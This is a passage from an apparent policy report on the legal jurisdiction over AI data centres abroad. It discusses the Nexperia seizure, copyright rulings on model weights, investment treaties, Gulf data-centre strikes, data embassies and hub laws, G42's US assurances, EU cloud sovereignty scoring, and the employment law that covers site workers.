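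Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it indirectly since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no Dutch government had used before. The order allowed him to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Normal production could continue.

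The minister accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the order barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. This is a broad reading of the Act. Article 2 lets ministers order companies to preserve goods, leave them unused or keep them in a certain place, so they are available in an emergency. An order under Article 2 could easily keep AI chips in a building. If the minister's reading is right, it could also stop a local company from giving up its rights in a model.

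A court, not the minister, took control away from the owner. Members of Nexperia's board had requested an investigation from the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. In rulings on 7, 8 and 13 October, the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator.

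The Chamber ordered a full investigation in February 2026 and left these measures in place. Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary, Yuching Holding, which has only lost its majority of votes for the time being. The court also states that the minister's order played no role in its decision. (Other governments can do this without a court. In September 2022 Germany's economics ministry put the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the control of a federal regulator.)

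American export controls gave the Dutch government a strong reason to act against Nexperia's foreign owner, though it denies that it acted under American pressure. On 29 September 2025, the day before the order, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on the list. Dutch court papers record American officials saying in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption.

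China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which disrupted supplies to European carmakers. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a "constructive step" after talks in which China had allowed some chip exports to resume, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Nexperia still had to tell the minister about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

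The dispute continued after the suspension because the court's measures remained in place. Nexperia had lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, including plants that finish and package its chips. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports the resulting charges for 2025, when Nexperia's revenue was $2.04 billion.

Wingtech has fought back in Chinese courts. Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) reports that a court in Dongguan froze shares worth about 2.14 billion yuan in the five subsidiaries, as part of a damages claim for 8 billion yuan. On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says fines could total €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*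 (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

The Dutch authorities thus gained control of the head office and the shareholder votes, but not of the factories in China. A government that took over the American operator of the example campus would instead control the machines and the local staff, but the head office in the United States could lock the local company out of its software and accounts.

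### How copyright courts reach the weights

Copyright law gives the host state's courts a more direct way to reach the weights, because it restricts making and handling copies on the state's territory. In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model can be an illegal copy of the works used to train it.

The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It held that the model itself contained the lyrics and that storing them there was a reproduction, even though the model consists only of numbers. European copyright law allows some copying for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections). Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this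 exception to preparing the training data, but not to the training itself.

The Munich court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. On the court's reasoning, the order covers a German server holding the weights of a model that has memorised the lyrics. Blocking the lyrics in the chatbot's answers wouldn't be enough to comply, because the copy would still be on the server. Moving the server to France wouldn't be enough either, because the court treated displaying the lyrics to users as a second infringement.

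OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the lower court ruled largely for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, and that this judgment isn't final either.

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that during the trial Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. British copyright law doesn't cover copies that a company makes on servers in another country.

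Getty still argued that Stability had illegally imported the finished model into Britain. British law restricts the import of an "article" if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Lawmakers wrote the rule with things like pirated books in mind, but the judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. However, she held that the article must contain a copy of the protected work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights do not (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*).

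The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because both courts asked whether the weights contain a copy. The evidence in Munich was lyrics that the model reproduced almost word for word, while the judge in London found that the model in that case stored no pictures. A British judge who saw a model reproduce whole songs might well find an infringing copy.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the Court of Appeal hearing, which was due in the week of 9 November 2026. Taylor Wessing (2026) point out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brought weights into Britain. The web version ran on servers abroad, so it would presumably remain lawful even if Getty won.

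These rulings don't bind courts in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, but a court there could apply the same reasoning to a copy on the example campus. This risk is lower in Singapore than in most places, because its Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for computational data analysis, including by companies, if the copier has lawful access to the works. A developer should check the local copyright exceptions before choosing a site for training a model abroad, since they may determine whether it can lawfully train there.

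### Compensation for a seized site

In an expropriation, the state takes property from its owner, usually for good. The UAE's constitution allows this only for the public benefit and with just compensation, and Malaysia's requires adequate compensation. International law also protects foreign owners by requiring that the taking serve a public purpose, not discriminate and come with compensation. A state that breaks these rules owes full reparation. The Permanent Court of International Justice established this in 1928, in a case about a German-owned factory that Poland had taken over at Chorzów.

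The international rules do little for the owner of the example campus, which has around $2 billion of servers to lose, because it is a host-state company and has to rely on its own country's courts. The American operator and developer can use the rules because they are foreign, but they mainly stand to lose contracts and the local copy of the weights. Compensation would also be a poor remedy for the developer, because it can't make the weights secret again.

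An investment treaty is valuable mainly because it usually lets a foreign company bring its own claim against the host state in international arbitration. Without one, the company normally has to persuade its own government to take up the claim. The United States has few such treaties with the countries that host its AI chips.

| Host state | American treaty that protects investors | Can an American company start arbitration under it? |
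|---|---|---|
| UAE | None | No |
| Saudi Arabia | None | No |
| Bahrain | Investment treaty, in force since 2001 | Yes |
| Oman | Free trade agreement, in force since 2009 | Yes |
| Singapore | Free trade agreement, in force since 2004 | Yes |
| Thailand | Treaty of Amity of 1966 | No, the US government must bring the claim |
| Malaysia | None | No |
| Indonesia | None | No |

An American company can partly fill the gap by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the host. Britain, for example, has had one with the UAE since 1993. The company has to do this before a dispute is foreseeable. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia over plain cigarette packaging because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after that point.

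Wingtech may soon test whether an investment treaty protects an owner when the host state takes control of a company without taking ownership. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech says it could claim its losses under such a treaty. China and the Netherlands have had one since 2004. A tribunal would have to decide whether a temporary loss of voting rights amounts to expropriation or breaches another of the treaty's terms. The Dutch government could reply that it suspended its own order after seven weeks and that an independent court imposed the remaining restrictions. International law weakens that reply, because it holds a state responsible for the acts of its courts as well as its ministers.

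Suing the host in an American court is harder still. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, foreign states are immune from suit unless an exception applies. One exception covers property taken in violation of international law, but the Supreme Court held in *Germany v. Philipp* (2021) that it doesn't cover a state's taking of its own nationals' property, so the owner of the example campus couldn't use it. The operator or developer might succeed if its property ended up with a state-owned company that does business in the United States.

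An investor who wins a claim against a host state must still find state assets from which to collect. The state's embassies, its military property and most of its central bank's reserves are normally immune. Hajjaji therefore advises investors to consider a waiver of immunity when they draft the contract, since they have far less bargaining power after the state has seized the site.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

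The host state is also the only government entitled to defend the site on the ground, unless it invites others to help, though Iran showed in 2026 that its defence may not be enough.

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres on 1 March, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

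Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reported in July 2026 that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. The Revolutionary Guards had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

Amazon would probably find it hard to recover its losses from the host governments. The American treaty with Bahrain entitles investors to "full protection and security", but arbitrators generally read such clauses as requiring reasonable care rather than guaranteeing safety. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay for a shrimp farm destroyed during an army operation against rebels, because the government had neglected precautions it could have taken. Amazon would need to show a similar failure by Bahrain, which is hard when the attacker is another state's missile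 force. In the UAE, Amazon has no American treaty to rely on.

The attacks have made the Gulf less attractive even for sites that Iran never hits. In a Just Security scenario, the war delays construction by six months and adds 10% to building costs, excluding computing equipment, while war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE probably earns less than one in the United States. Insurance for the example campus would cost about $15 million a year, much less than the revenue lost in a six-month delay.

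A host can require thicker walls or station air defences nearby, but Brookings notes that both are expensive and may fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones. A developer can protect its service better by keeping spare capacity in another country, though the host's data-localisation rules may stop it from moving some customers there.

### How much leverage a host has

Brookings is concerned that host states could gain "structural leverage" without seizing anything, if American companies come to depend on data centres abroad. The states could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the companies couldn't move out quickly or cheaply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of oil exporters. They argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power could do real harm if others believed it would switch that computing power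 off.

The usual reply is that a host can't keep a seized site useful for long. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves point out that the hardware still depends on foreign supply chains and that a model falls behind without updates from its developer. The United States could also deny the host new chips.

At the fault rate Meta had when training Llama 3, the example campus would still have more than 90% of its 35,000 chips after a year without spare parts. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, and faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days, which corresponds to roughly 8% of the chips a year. Some of those faults probably needed only a restart, so the share of chips that died would be lower. Technicians could also strip broken servers to repair others.

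Software problems would hinder a host state that seized a data centre, but they probably wouldn't stop it from using the site. The operator could block access to its management tools, and the host's engineers would have to replace them. They could then run open-weight models, including good Chinese ones, without anyone's keys or permission. A seized campus would therefore remain useful for several years.

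American export law might not stop the host from using the seized chips either. In most countries, handing them to a ministry without a BIS licence could violate the EAR. But the UAE's government agencies are already approved recipients, so a seizure by an Emirati ministry might breach only the terms of an earlier licence or a contract. BIS could withdraw the approval, but only after the seizure.

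A state that wants to be an AI hub is still unlikely to seize a site outright, because it would lose access to future chips. A slow permit or a "temporary" power shortage is a more believable threat, since the host can deny that it was deliberate and can reverse it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a few weeks of disruption would put pressure on the company.

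The threat is most credible when foreigners own the site. On the example campus, a power cut would also hurt the host-state company that owns the chips, and perhaps the government if it has invested in that company. If an American cloud company owned everything, a power cut would lose the host some tax and jobs, but the American company would bear most of the loss.

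## Agreements that share or shift jurisdiction

A host state can promise in advance not to use some of its powers over a data centre, and a few states have offered to do so to attract foreign customers. Other arrangements give the exporting state more authority over a site, for example by turning the company that owns it into an American one. The strength of each arrangement depends largely on who has agreed to it, because a contract between two companies can't keep the host's police out of a server room, as a treaty can.

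### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia set up the first data embassy, a server site in one state that another state's law or immunity protects. Its government wanted a copy of essential records abroad in case an attack disabled its servers at home. It could have argued that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, also covers a data embassy. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia didn't want to be the first to test that argument in court, so it negotiated a separate treaty with Luxembourg.

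The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies, 2017), signed in June 2017, makes the server room "inviolable" under Article 3. Luxembourg's police, soldiers and court officers may not enter without the approval of Estonia's representative, and nobody may search the room or seize anything in it. Luxembourg may presume that approval only if a fire or similar emergency requires immediate protective measures, so the exception does not cover a minister who wants to use the servers in a national crisis.

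The treaty binds only the two states, and only they can bring a claim under it. Three arbitrators hear any claim. If one state refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do it, so a refusal can't block the case. Either state can end the treaty with 24 months' notice. Even then, Luxembourg may hand the servers only to a representative of Estonia. If it can't identify one, as might happen if another country occupied Estonia, it must protect the servers as it protects its own archives.

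A private developer would not benefit from a treaty like this, because it covers equipment Estonia owns and data Estonia stores. But if the Estonian government bought a copy of a model and ran it on those servers, the weights would probably count as Estonian archives. Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

### Bahrain's law for foreign customers

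Bahraini law can also protect private companies. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, Bahrain, 2018) gives the courts and authorities of a foreign customer's home state "exclusive jurisdiction" over the customer's content in a Bahraini data centre. That content includes software and data the customer uploads, and any "computational results" it obtains from the service.

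Model weights fit this definition well. Weights that an American developer sends to Bahrain are software or data, and weights that it trains there are the result of a computation. For American law to apply, the developer would have to sign the cloud contract through a company established in the United States. If it signed through an Irish subsidiary, Irish law would apply, and a Bahraini subsidiary wouldn't count as a foreign customer.

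The law also commits Bahrain in advance to enforcing certain foreign orders on its territory, a commitment foreign authorities rarely have abroad. If the law applied to the United States, an American court could order the operator in Bahrain to preserve or disclose a developer's files. Once the order was final, a Bahraini judge or the Attorney General would have to enforce it on request. This duty covers orders to give access to content, disclose it or keep it intact. It is much less clear that Bahrain would have to help with an order to erase a model.

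The operator must send the Attorney General a copy of every foreign order it receives. An American company could face conflicting duties if a US court has told it to keep the order secret.

The law has two large gaps. It applies only to states and data centres that Bahrain's Council of Ministers has designated by regulation, so a developer needs to check that both its country and its site are covered. It also covers only content. The chips, the building and the power supply remain under ordinary Bahraini law, so an official could cut off the electricity without claiming jurisdiction over the weights.

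Enforcement is weaker than under the Estonian treaty, because a developer that thought the police had broken the law would have to complain to Bahrain's own courts. The Council can also withdraw a designation, after which the protection lasts another 120 days. That is plenty of time to delete the weights or copy them to another country, but it would be tight for moving 486 racks of chips.

### Saudi Arabia's draft hub law

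In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that combines the two approaches. A hub can be a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes the draft's three types of hub.

| Type of hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | What it requires | Would it cover a private developer's weights? |
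|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | A treaty with Saudi Arabia | Only a copy that the government itself hosts |
| Extended | A private operator | The law of the state that signed the treaty | A treaty with Saudi Arabia | Probably, since the hub may host private data and applications |
| Virtual | A Saudi-incorporated cloud provider | The law of a designated foreign state | Approval of the provider by a Saudi authority | Yes, as hosted software or data |

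The extended hub would suit the example campus best. The United States would sign a treaty, and American law would apply to the American operator's hall. But Pinsent Masons note that the foreign government, here the United States, would have to guarantee that the operator follows the relevant laws and international best practice. Washington might hesitate to guarantee that for a private cloud company. CMS also find it unclear whether an extended hub would have the same diplomatic-style immunities as a private hub.

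The virtual hub resembles Bahrain's scheme and needs no treaty. The courts of the designated state could issue binding orders about customers' content, and Saudi authorities would help carry them out. Without a treaty, however, the developer would depend on the Saudi government's continued willingness to apply the law.

For all three types, the Council of Ministers could end the arrangement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations broke down, which is when a developer would most want protection. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* explains that a virtual hub's customers would keep their privileges for a transitional period, such as 120 days, while the treaty would set the period for the other two types.

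Saudi Arabia does not seem to have adopted the law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* records that it has not been enacted, and it is missing from the new Saudi measures that DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) highlighted in July. A company building in Riyadh now should assume that ordinary Saudi law applies to everything on the site.

### American assurances from the UAE

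In the UAE, the United States has instead sought promises about how companies will guard and use American technology. The main arrangement between the two governments is a May 2025 framework on AI cooperation. In the Federal Register, BIS described the licence-free deliveries it allowed in July 2026 as consistent with that framework.

Officials have disclosed the general bargain but few of its terms. After the two governments met in March 2026, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The partnership reportedly permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. Public descriptions do not specify whether the framework is legally binding or whether American officials may enter a site. They also do not specify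 what either government can do if the other breaks its commitments, though in practice the American remedy is to stop supplying the chips.

An older set of promises came with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024. G42 removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and gave Microsoft a seat on its board. Microsoft said the American and Emirati governments had also agreed to binding assurances, the first of their kind. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

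Microsoft said in 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This means it does not have to sue a politically powerful company in Emirati courts. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and does business with it, so it has reasons to settle a breach quietly. The full agreement is not public, so it is hard to judge whether the American government could force Microsoft to act.

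In February 2026 G42 announced a voluntary scheme to track its chips with cryptography and check who uses them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to its clusters in the UAE (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). After the March meeting, the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea.

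Such a system could fill much of the reporting gap that the July rule left. It would also avoid most of the legal trouble with inspections, because G42 would send the information itself and no American official would have to enter the site. The weak point is that G42 could stop sending the information, or its government could tell it to stop.

G42 and the Emirati government are also hard to separate. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. His position makes G42 more likely to be able to keep promises that need the state's cooperation, but it also means that nobody independent of the state is in charge of the company if the government withdraws that cooperation.

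### Making G42 an American company

The July rule would extend American authority further by changing who owns the chips. BIS wrote that G42 and its affiliate Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval to receive chips without a licence. The rule does not define "U.S. company", which could mean a company that is incorporated in the United States, has its head office there, has an American parent or is majority-owned by American shareholders.

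International law normally determines a company's nationality by where it is incorporated. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim for a company incorporated in Canada, even though most of its shareholders were reportedly Belgian. On that approach, G42 would remain an Emirati company even if Americans bought 51% of it. BIS can use a different test for its own rule, but the choice of test affects how much authority the United States gains.

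| Possible structure | What the United States gains | What stays under Emirati law |
|---|---|---|
| American majority shareholder in the existing company | Authority over the shareholder, which can use its votes | The company, its board and the site |
| New American parent above the existing company | Authority over the parent, including its records and money | The Emirati subsidiaries and the site |
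| New American company that owns the chips | Direct authority over the chips' owner | The site, local permits and any local operator |

All three would improve the American legal position. If the data centre's owner or parent company were American, the United States could base its jurisdiction on nationality instead of its own security. It could demand records from a head office in the United States and fine a company with assets there.

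The UAE would keep its power over the land, the electricity and the people on the site, whoever owned the shares. Under the first two structures it would also keep its power over the Emirati company. Its courts might, for example, suspend an American shareholder's voting rights, as the Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's in Nexperia. The Emirati government could also ask for a special share with a veto over important decisions. If BIS accepted such a share, G42 might count as American while Abu Dhabi could still block the decisions it cared about most.

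American ownership could give the UAE more leverage in one respect, because foreigners would bear most of the cost if the UAE cut power to a G42 data centre.

American ownership would give G42 less security than TNW suggests. TNW argues that it appeals to G42 because it is the only structure that doesn't need renewing, and that it "converts a licence into a property right". But BIS approves even American companies by name in the UAE and can change its rules, and being American didn't protect Anthropic from the order of June 2026. If G42 became American, it would also still need a licence to rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

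It would probably gain some freedom elsewhere. With an American parent, it might qualify for the November rule's exemption in Malaysia and the other four countries, which would help it build abroad as well as at home.

G42 seems to be considering a sale but hasn't announced one. On 15 July 2026, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was thinking of selling some shares to American investors. By September, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW and based on unnamed sources, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about an American majority shareholder or a new company in the United States. They had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment. No completed deal had become public by early December.

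BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the companies must apply again if they fail to become American. But under the regulation itself, their approval expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no automatic exception for a company that has changed its nationality. Steptoe also describes the expiry as automatic. G42 would therefore need BIS to act to keep its approval, even if it completed a sale in time.

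A request for new approval can take 30 days, so the company would be wise to apply by early March. BIS could also extend the approval. That would suit both sides if a sale were close but unfinished, though it would remove much of the pressure on G42 to complete the sale.

### Free zones and contracts

Companies can arrange some matters without help from the US government. The UAE has dozens of free zones, whose main attractions are usually full foreign ownership, lower taxes and simpler customs procedures. Two of them, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, also have their own civil and commercial laws and English-language courts. Abu Dhabi Global Market applies English common law directly.

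These zones are still Emirati territory. Federal criminal law applies in both financial centres, so an owner there can have a commercial dispute heard under English law and still face a search by Emirati police. American export rules also apply in the free zones, so an owner there needs a licence to sell advanced chips to an unapproved company in the rest of the country.

Companies outside a free zone can also choose which law governs their contract and who decides their disputes. The owner and operator of the example campus could agree on English law and arbitration in London or Singapore. The losing side would find the decision hard to ignore, because the New York Convention of 1958 generally requires courts in more than 170 states, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the United States, to enforce foreign arbitral awards. A court can refuse for a few reasons, such as a conflict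 with its own country's public policy.

If the owner locks the operator out of the server hall in a rent dispute, the arbitrators can order the owner to let the operator back in and to pay for the interruption. If the police seal the hall instead, the arbitrators can't order them to leave, because the police never signed the contract. The companies also can't contract out of an American licence condition or a Malaysian search power.

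A contract can still settle what the companies do when an order arrives. It can require the owner to tell the operator immediately, unless the law forbids it, and to ask a local court to limit an overly broad search. It can let the developer erase its weights when the lease ends, but a clause requiring it to erase evidence during a police investigation could make matters much worse.

A contract with a state body can include a stabilisation clause, in which the state promises either not to apply certain new laws to the project or to pay for any resulting losses if it does. Arbitrators can award this compensation, but the clause usually won't stop the legislature from passing the law. The clause is therefore more useful against higher taxes than against an emergency order, because a government that believes its security is at stake may be willing to pay.

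### Europe's attempt to keep foreign law out

Many European policymakers see foreign jurisdiction over cloud services as a risk to reduce, even when the parties have carefully agreed to share it. One reason is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid American order, even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt. A contract under German law can't remove that duty. A European government that wants to avoid such orders has to consider who the provider is as well as where the server is.

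The European Commission has turned this concern into a method for buying cloud services. Under its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a public buyer assesses each bidder on eight objectives, and the bidder receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 for each. The buyer sets the minimum levels and rejects any bid that falls below one of them. In an explanation published in June, the European Commission (2026) calls SEAL-2 data sovereignty, SEAL-3 technological autonomy and SEAL-4 full sovereignty.

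The buyer then ranks the remaining bids with a separate score:

sovereignty score = sum of (weight of each objective × the bidder's score on it)

| Objective | Weight | Example of what it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who owns and controls the provider |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign law |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who controls the data and the keys |
| Operational | 15% | Whether Europeans can keep the service running |
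| Supply chain | 20% | Where hardware and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards and software |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Who handles security |
| Environmental | 5% | Energy use and resilience |

Legal exposure counts for only a tenth of the score, so a bidder with the worst legal score can outrank one with the best. A bidder that scores zero because foreign courts can reach everything it does, but 80% on all the other objectives, gets a total of 72%. A bidder with a perfect legal score and 65% on everything else gets 68.5%. A buyer that wants to keep out providers under American law therefore can't rely on the score alone and has to set a high enough minimum level.

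EuroStack (2025), an initiative for a European technology industry, proposes making control by European jurisdiction a condition of entry, applied before buyers compare bids. It warns of "sovereignty-washing", in which foreign providers sell adapted services as sovereign, and notes that these providers' chances under the Commission's method depend on the minimum level each buyer chooses. EuroStack's stricter rule would be clearer but would leave buyers with fewer bidders and perhaps higher prices. The Commission's method lets a buyer ask for more protection for defence records than for a public library's website.

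The Commission has already set minimum levels for all eight objectives in a €180 million cloud tender that it launched in 2025, according to European Cloud (2026). The approach could work fairly well for ordinary cloud services, because American authorities have much less leverage over a provider that has no American parent, staff or assets.

AI is harder to shield, because excluding American operators removes only part of American authority. Nvidia's chips remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations even in a European company's data centre, and the company's customers would still lose an American model if the Commerce Department repeated its June order. A cloud that depends on those chips also seems unlikely to reach full sovereignty in its supply chain. A European operator could protect itself better by running open-weight models, which no developer can switch off remotely.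 The United States could still threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but the existing ones would keep working.

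## Which employment law applies to the people on the site

Employment law depends mostly on where a person works. A change of owner can bring the chips under another state's authority, but it has little effect on the rights of the people who look after them. Emirati labour law protects an Indian technician in Abu Dhabi even if the employer is American and the contract names California law. Employment law gives workers rights against their employer, which can be hard to identify on a large site.

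### Who works on the site and for whom

Most of the people who ever work at an AI data centre are there to build it. The National (2025) reported in December that more than 5,000 people were working on the Stargate UAE site. In *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, Oracle executive Souders (2026) gives a figure of up to 9,000 workers for the company's site in Texas. Operators rarely publish how many people stay after the opening. A reasonable assumption for the example campus is 2,000 builders followed by 150 permanent staff.

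| Group | Usual employer | Law that normally protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and electricians | Subcontractors and labour agencies | Host state's |
| Guards and maintenance crew | The campus's owner or its contractors | Host state's |
| Server technicians | The operator's local company | Host state's |
| Seconded engineers | The operator or developer at home | Home state's during a short stay, plus the host's basic rules |
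| Remote administrators | The operator or developer | That of the country they work from |

A construction worker's employer may be several contracts away from the company that ordered the building. In March 2026, an electrical explosion at a Google site in Belgium badly burned a Romanian tester. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) reports that the tester worked through a Dutch recruitment agency on a week-by-week contract, and that the main electrical subcontractor was Irish. The tester told McNamara and Daalder that people had lost their jobs for refusing last-minute requests like the one that led to the accident.

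The agency disputes the account, and Belgium's labour inspectorate closed its investigation in October without finding wrongdoing. Google replied that its contracts require suppliers to follow local labour law and keep workers safe.

### How to find the applicable law

The clearest written method is Article 8 of the European Union's Rome I Regulation of 2008, which courts in every member state except Denmark use for employment contracts. It works roughly like this:

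1. Find the country in which, or from which, the employee habitually works. A temporary posting elsewhere doesn't change it.
2. If there is no such country, take the one where the office that hired the employee is.
3. If the contract clearly has a closer connection with another country, use that country's law instead.
4. If the contract names a different law, apply it, but let the employee keep any protection under the law from steps 1 to 3 that the parties can't contract out of.

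An American engineer might move permanently to a data centre in Frankfurt on a contract governed by Texas law, which lets employers dismiss staff without giving a reason. A German court could use Texas law to interpret a bonus clause in the contract, but the engineer would still have Germany's protection against dismissal. If the engineer instead came for four months and then returned to Texas, the habitual workplace would still be in Texas, but German rules on minimum pay, working hours and safety would apply during the visit.

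The tester in Belgium probably habitually worked there, since the contract ran from week to week at one site. The Dutch agency therefore couldn't have avoided Belgian protections by choosing Dutch law.

The UAE and Malaysia don't use Rome I, but their labour statutes apply to work on their territory, so site staff there are in much the same position. The UAE Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation's (MoHRE's) *Federal Decree-Law No. (33) of 2021 Regarding the Regulation of Employment Relationships* (2021) covers the private sector, including foreign employees. It doesn't cover police or soldiers, so any the government posts at the gate work under different rules from the owner's guards.

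Nobody may work in the UAE without a permit, and an employer who breaks this rule risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million dirhams ($27,000 to $272,000). A developer sending its own engineers to install a new model should arrange their permits in advance.

The two financial free zones, Abu Dhabi Global Market and the Dubai International Financial Centre, have their own employment laws, while most other free zones follow the federal law. According to Morgan Lewis' *Shifting Sands of Labor Law* (2025), Abu Dhabi Global Market's rules date from 2024, and its courts also consider constructive dismissal, in which an employer's conduct drives someone to resign. Registering a holding company in one of the two financial centres is unlikely to change the rights of technicians who work at a campus outside it.

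None of these host-state rules cover remote administrators. An administrator in Hyderabad may be able to restart every server in Abu Dhabi, but Indian law governs their employment.

### American law that follows citizens abroad

Three American statutes protect US citizens from job discrimination even when they work abroad. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the other two cover age and disability. All three apply to American employers and to foreign companies that an American employer controls. Courts assess control by looking at shared ownership, management and operations, and at who controls labour relations.

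Congress extended Title VII abroad in 1991, a few months after the Supreme Court held that it didn't protect an American working for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia. On the example campus, these statutes protect an American engineer whom the operator employs, but not an Indian colleague on the same shift or an American who works for the host-state owner. American rules on minimum wages and overtime don't apply to anyone there.

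An employer has a defence if obeying the American statute would mean breaking the law of the country where the workplace is. In *Mahoney v. RFE/RL* (1995), American employees of a US-funded broadcaster in Munich lost their jobs at 65 under a German collective agreement. The broadcaster had asked its works council, the elected body that represents staff in a German workplace, to let them stay, but the council refused. A federal appeals court accepted the defence because German law made the agreement binding. A customer's preference or a local custom would not give the employer this defence.

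### Background checks and monitoring

A developer that stores valuable weights on the campus will want to know who can physically access the servers, to monitor those people and to remove anyone it distrusts. But it doesn't employ the operator's technicians, so it has to obtain these measures through its contract with the operator, and the operator must apply them lawfully.

Germany is a demanding EU host. Malaysian law differs from both German and Emirati law in ways that matter for security.

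| Measure | UAE | Germany | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Common, often with a police certificate | Only as far as the job requires | Possible with notice and usually consent |
| Continuous monitoring | Possible, with written consent advisable | Needs the works council's agreement | Possible with notice and usually consent |
| Quick dismissal | Without notice for listed misconduct, otherwise 30 to 90 days | Only after consulting the works council, if there is one | Needs just cause or excuse |
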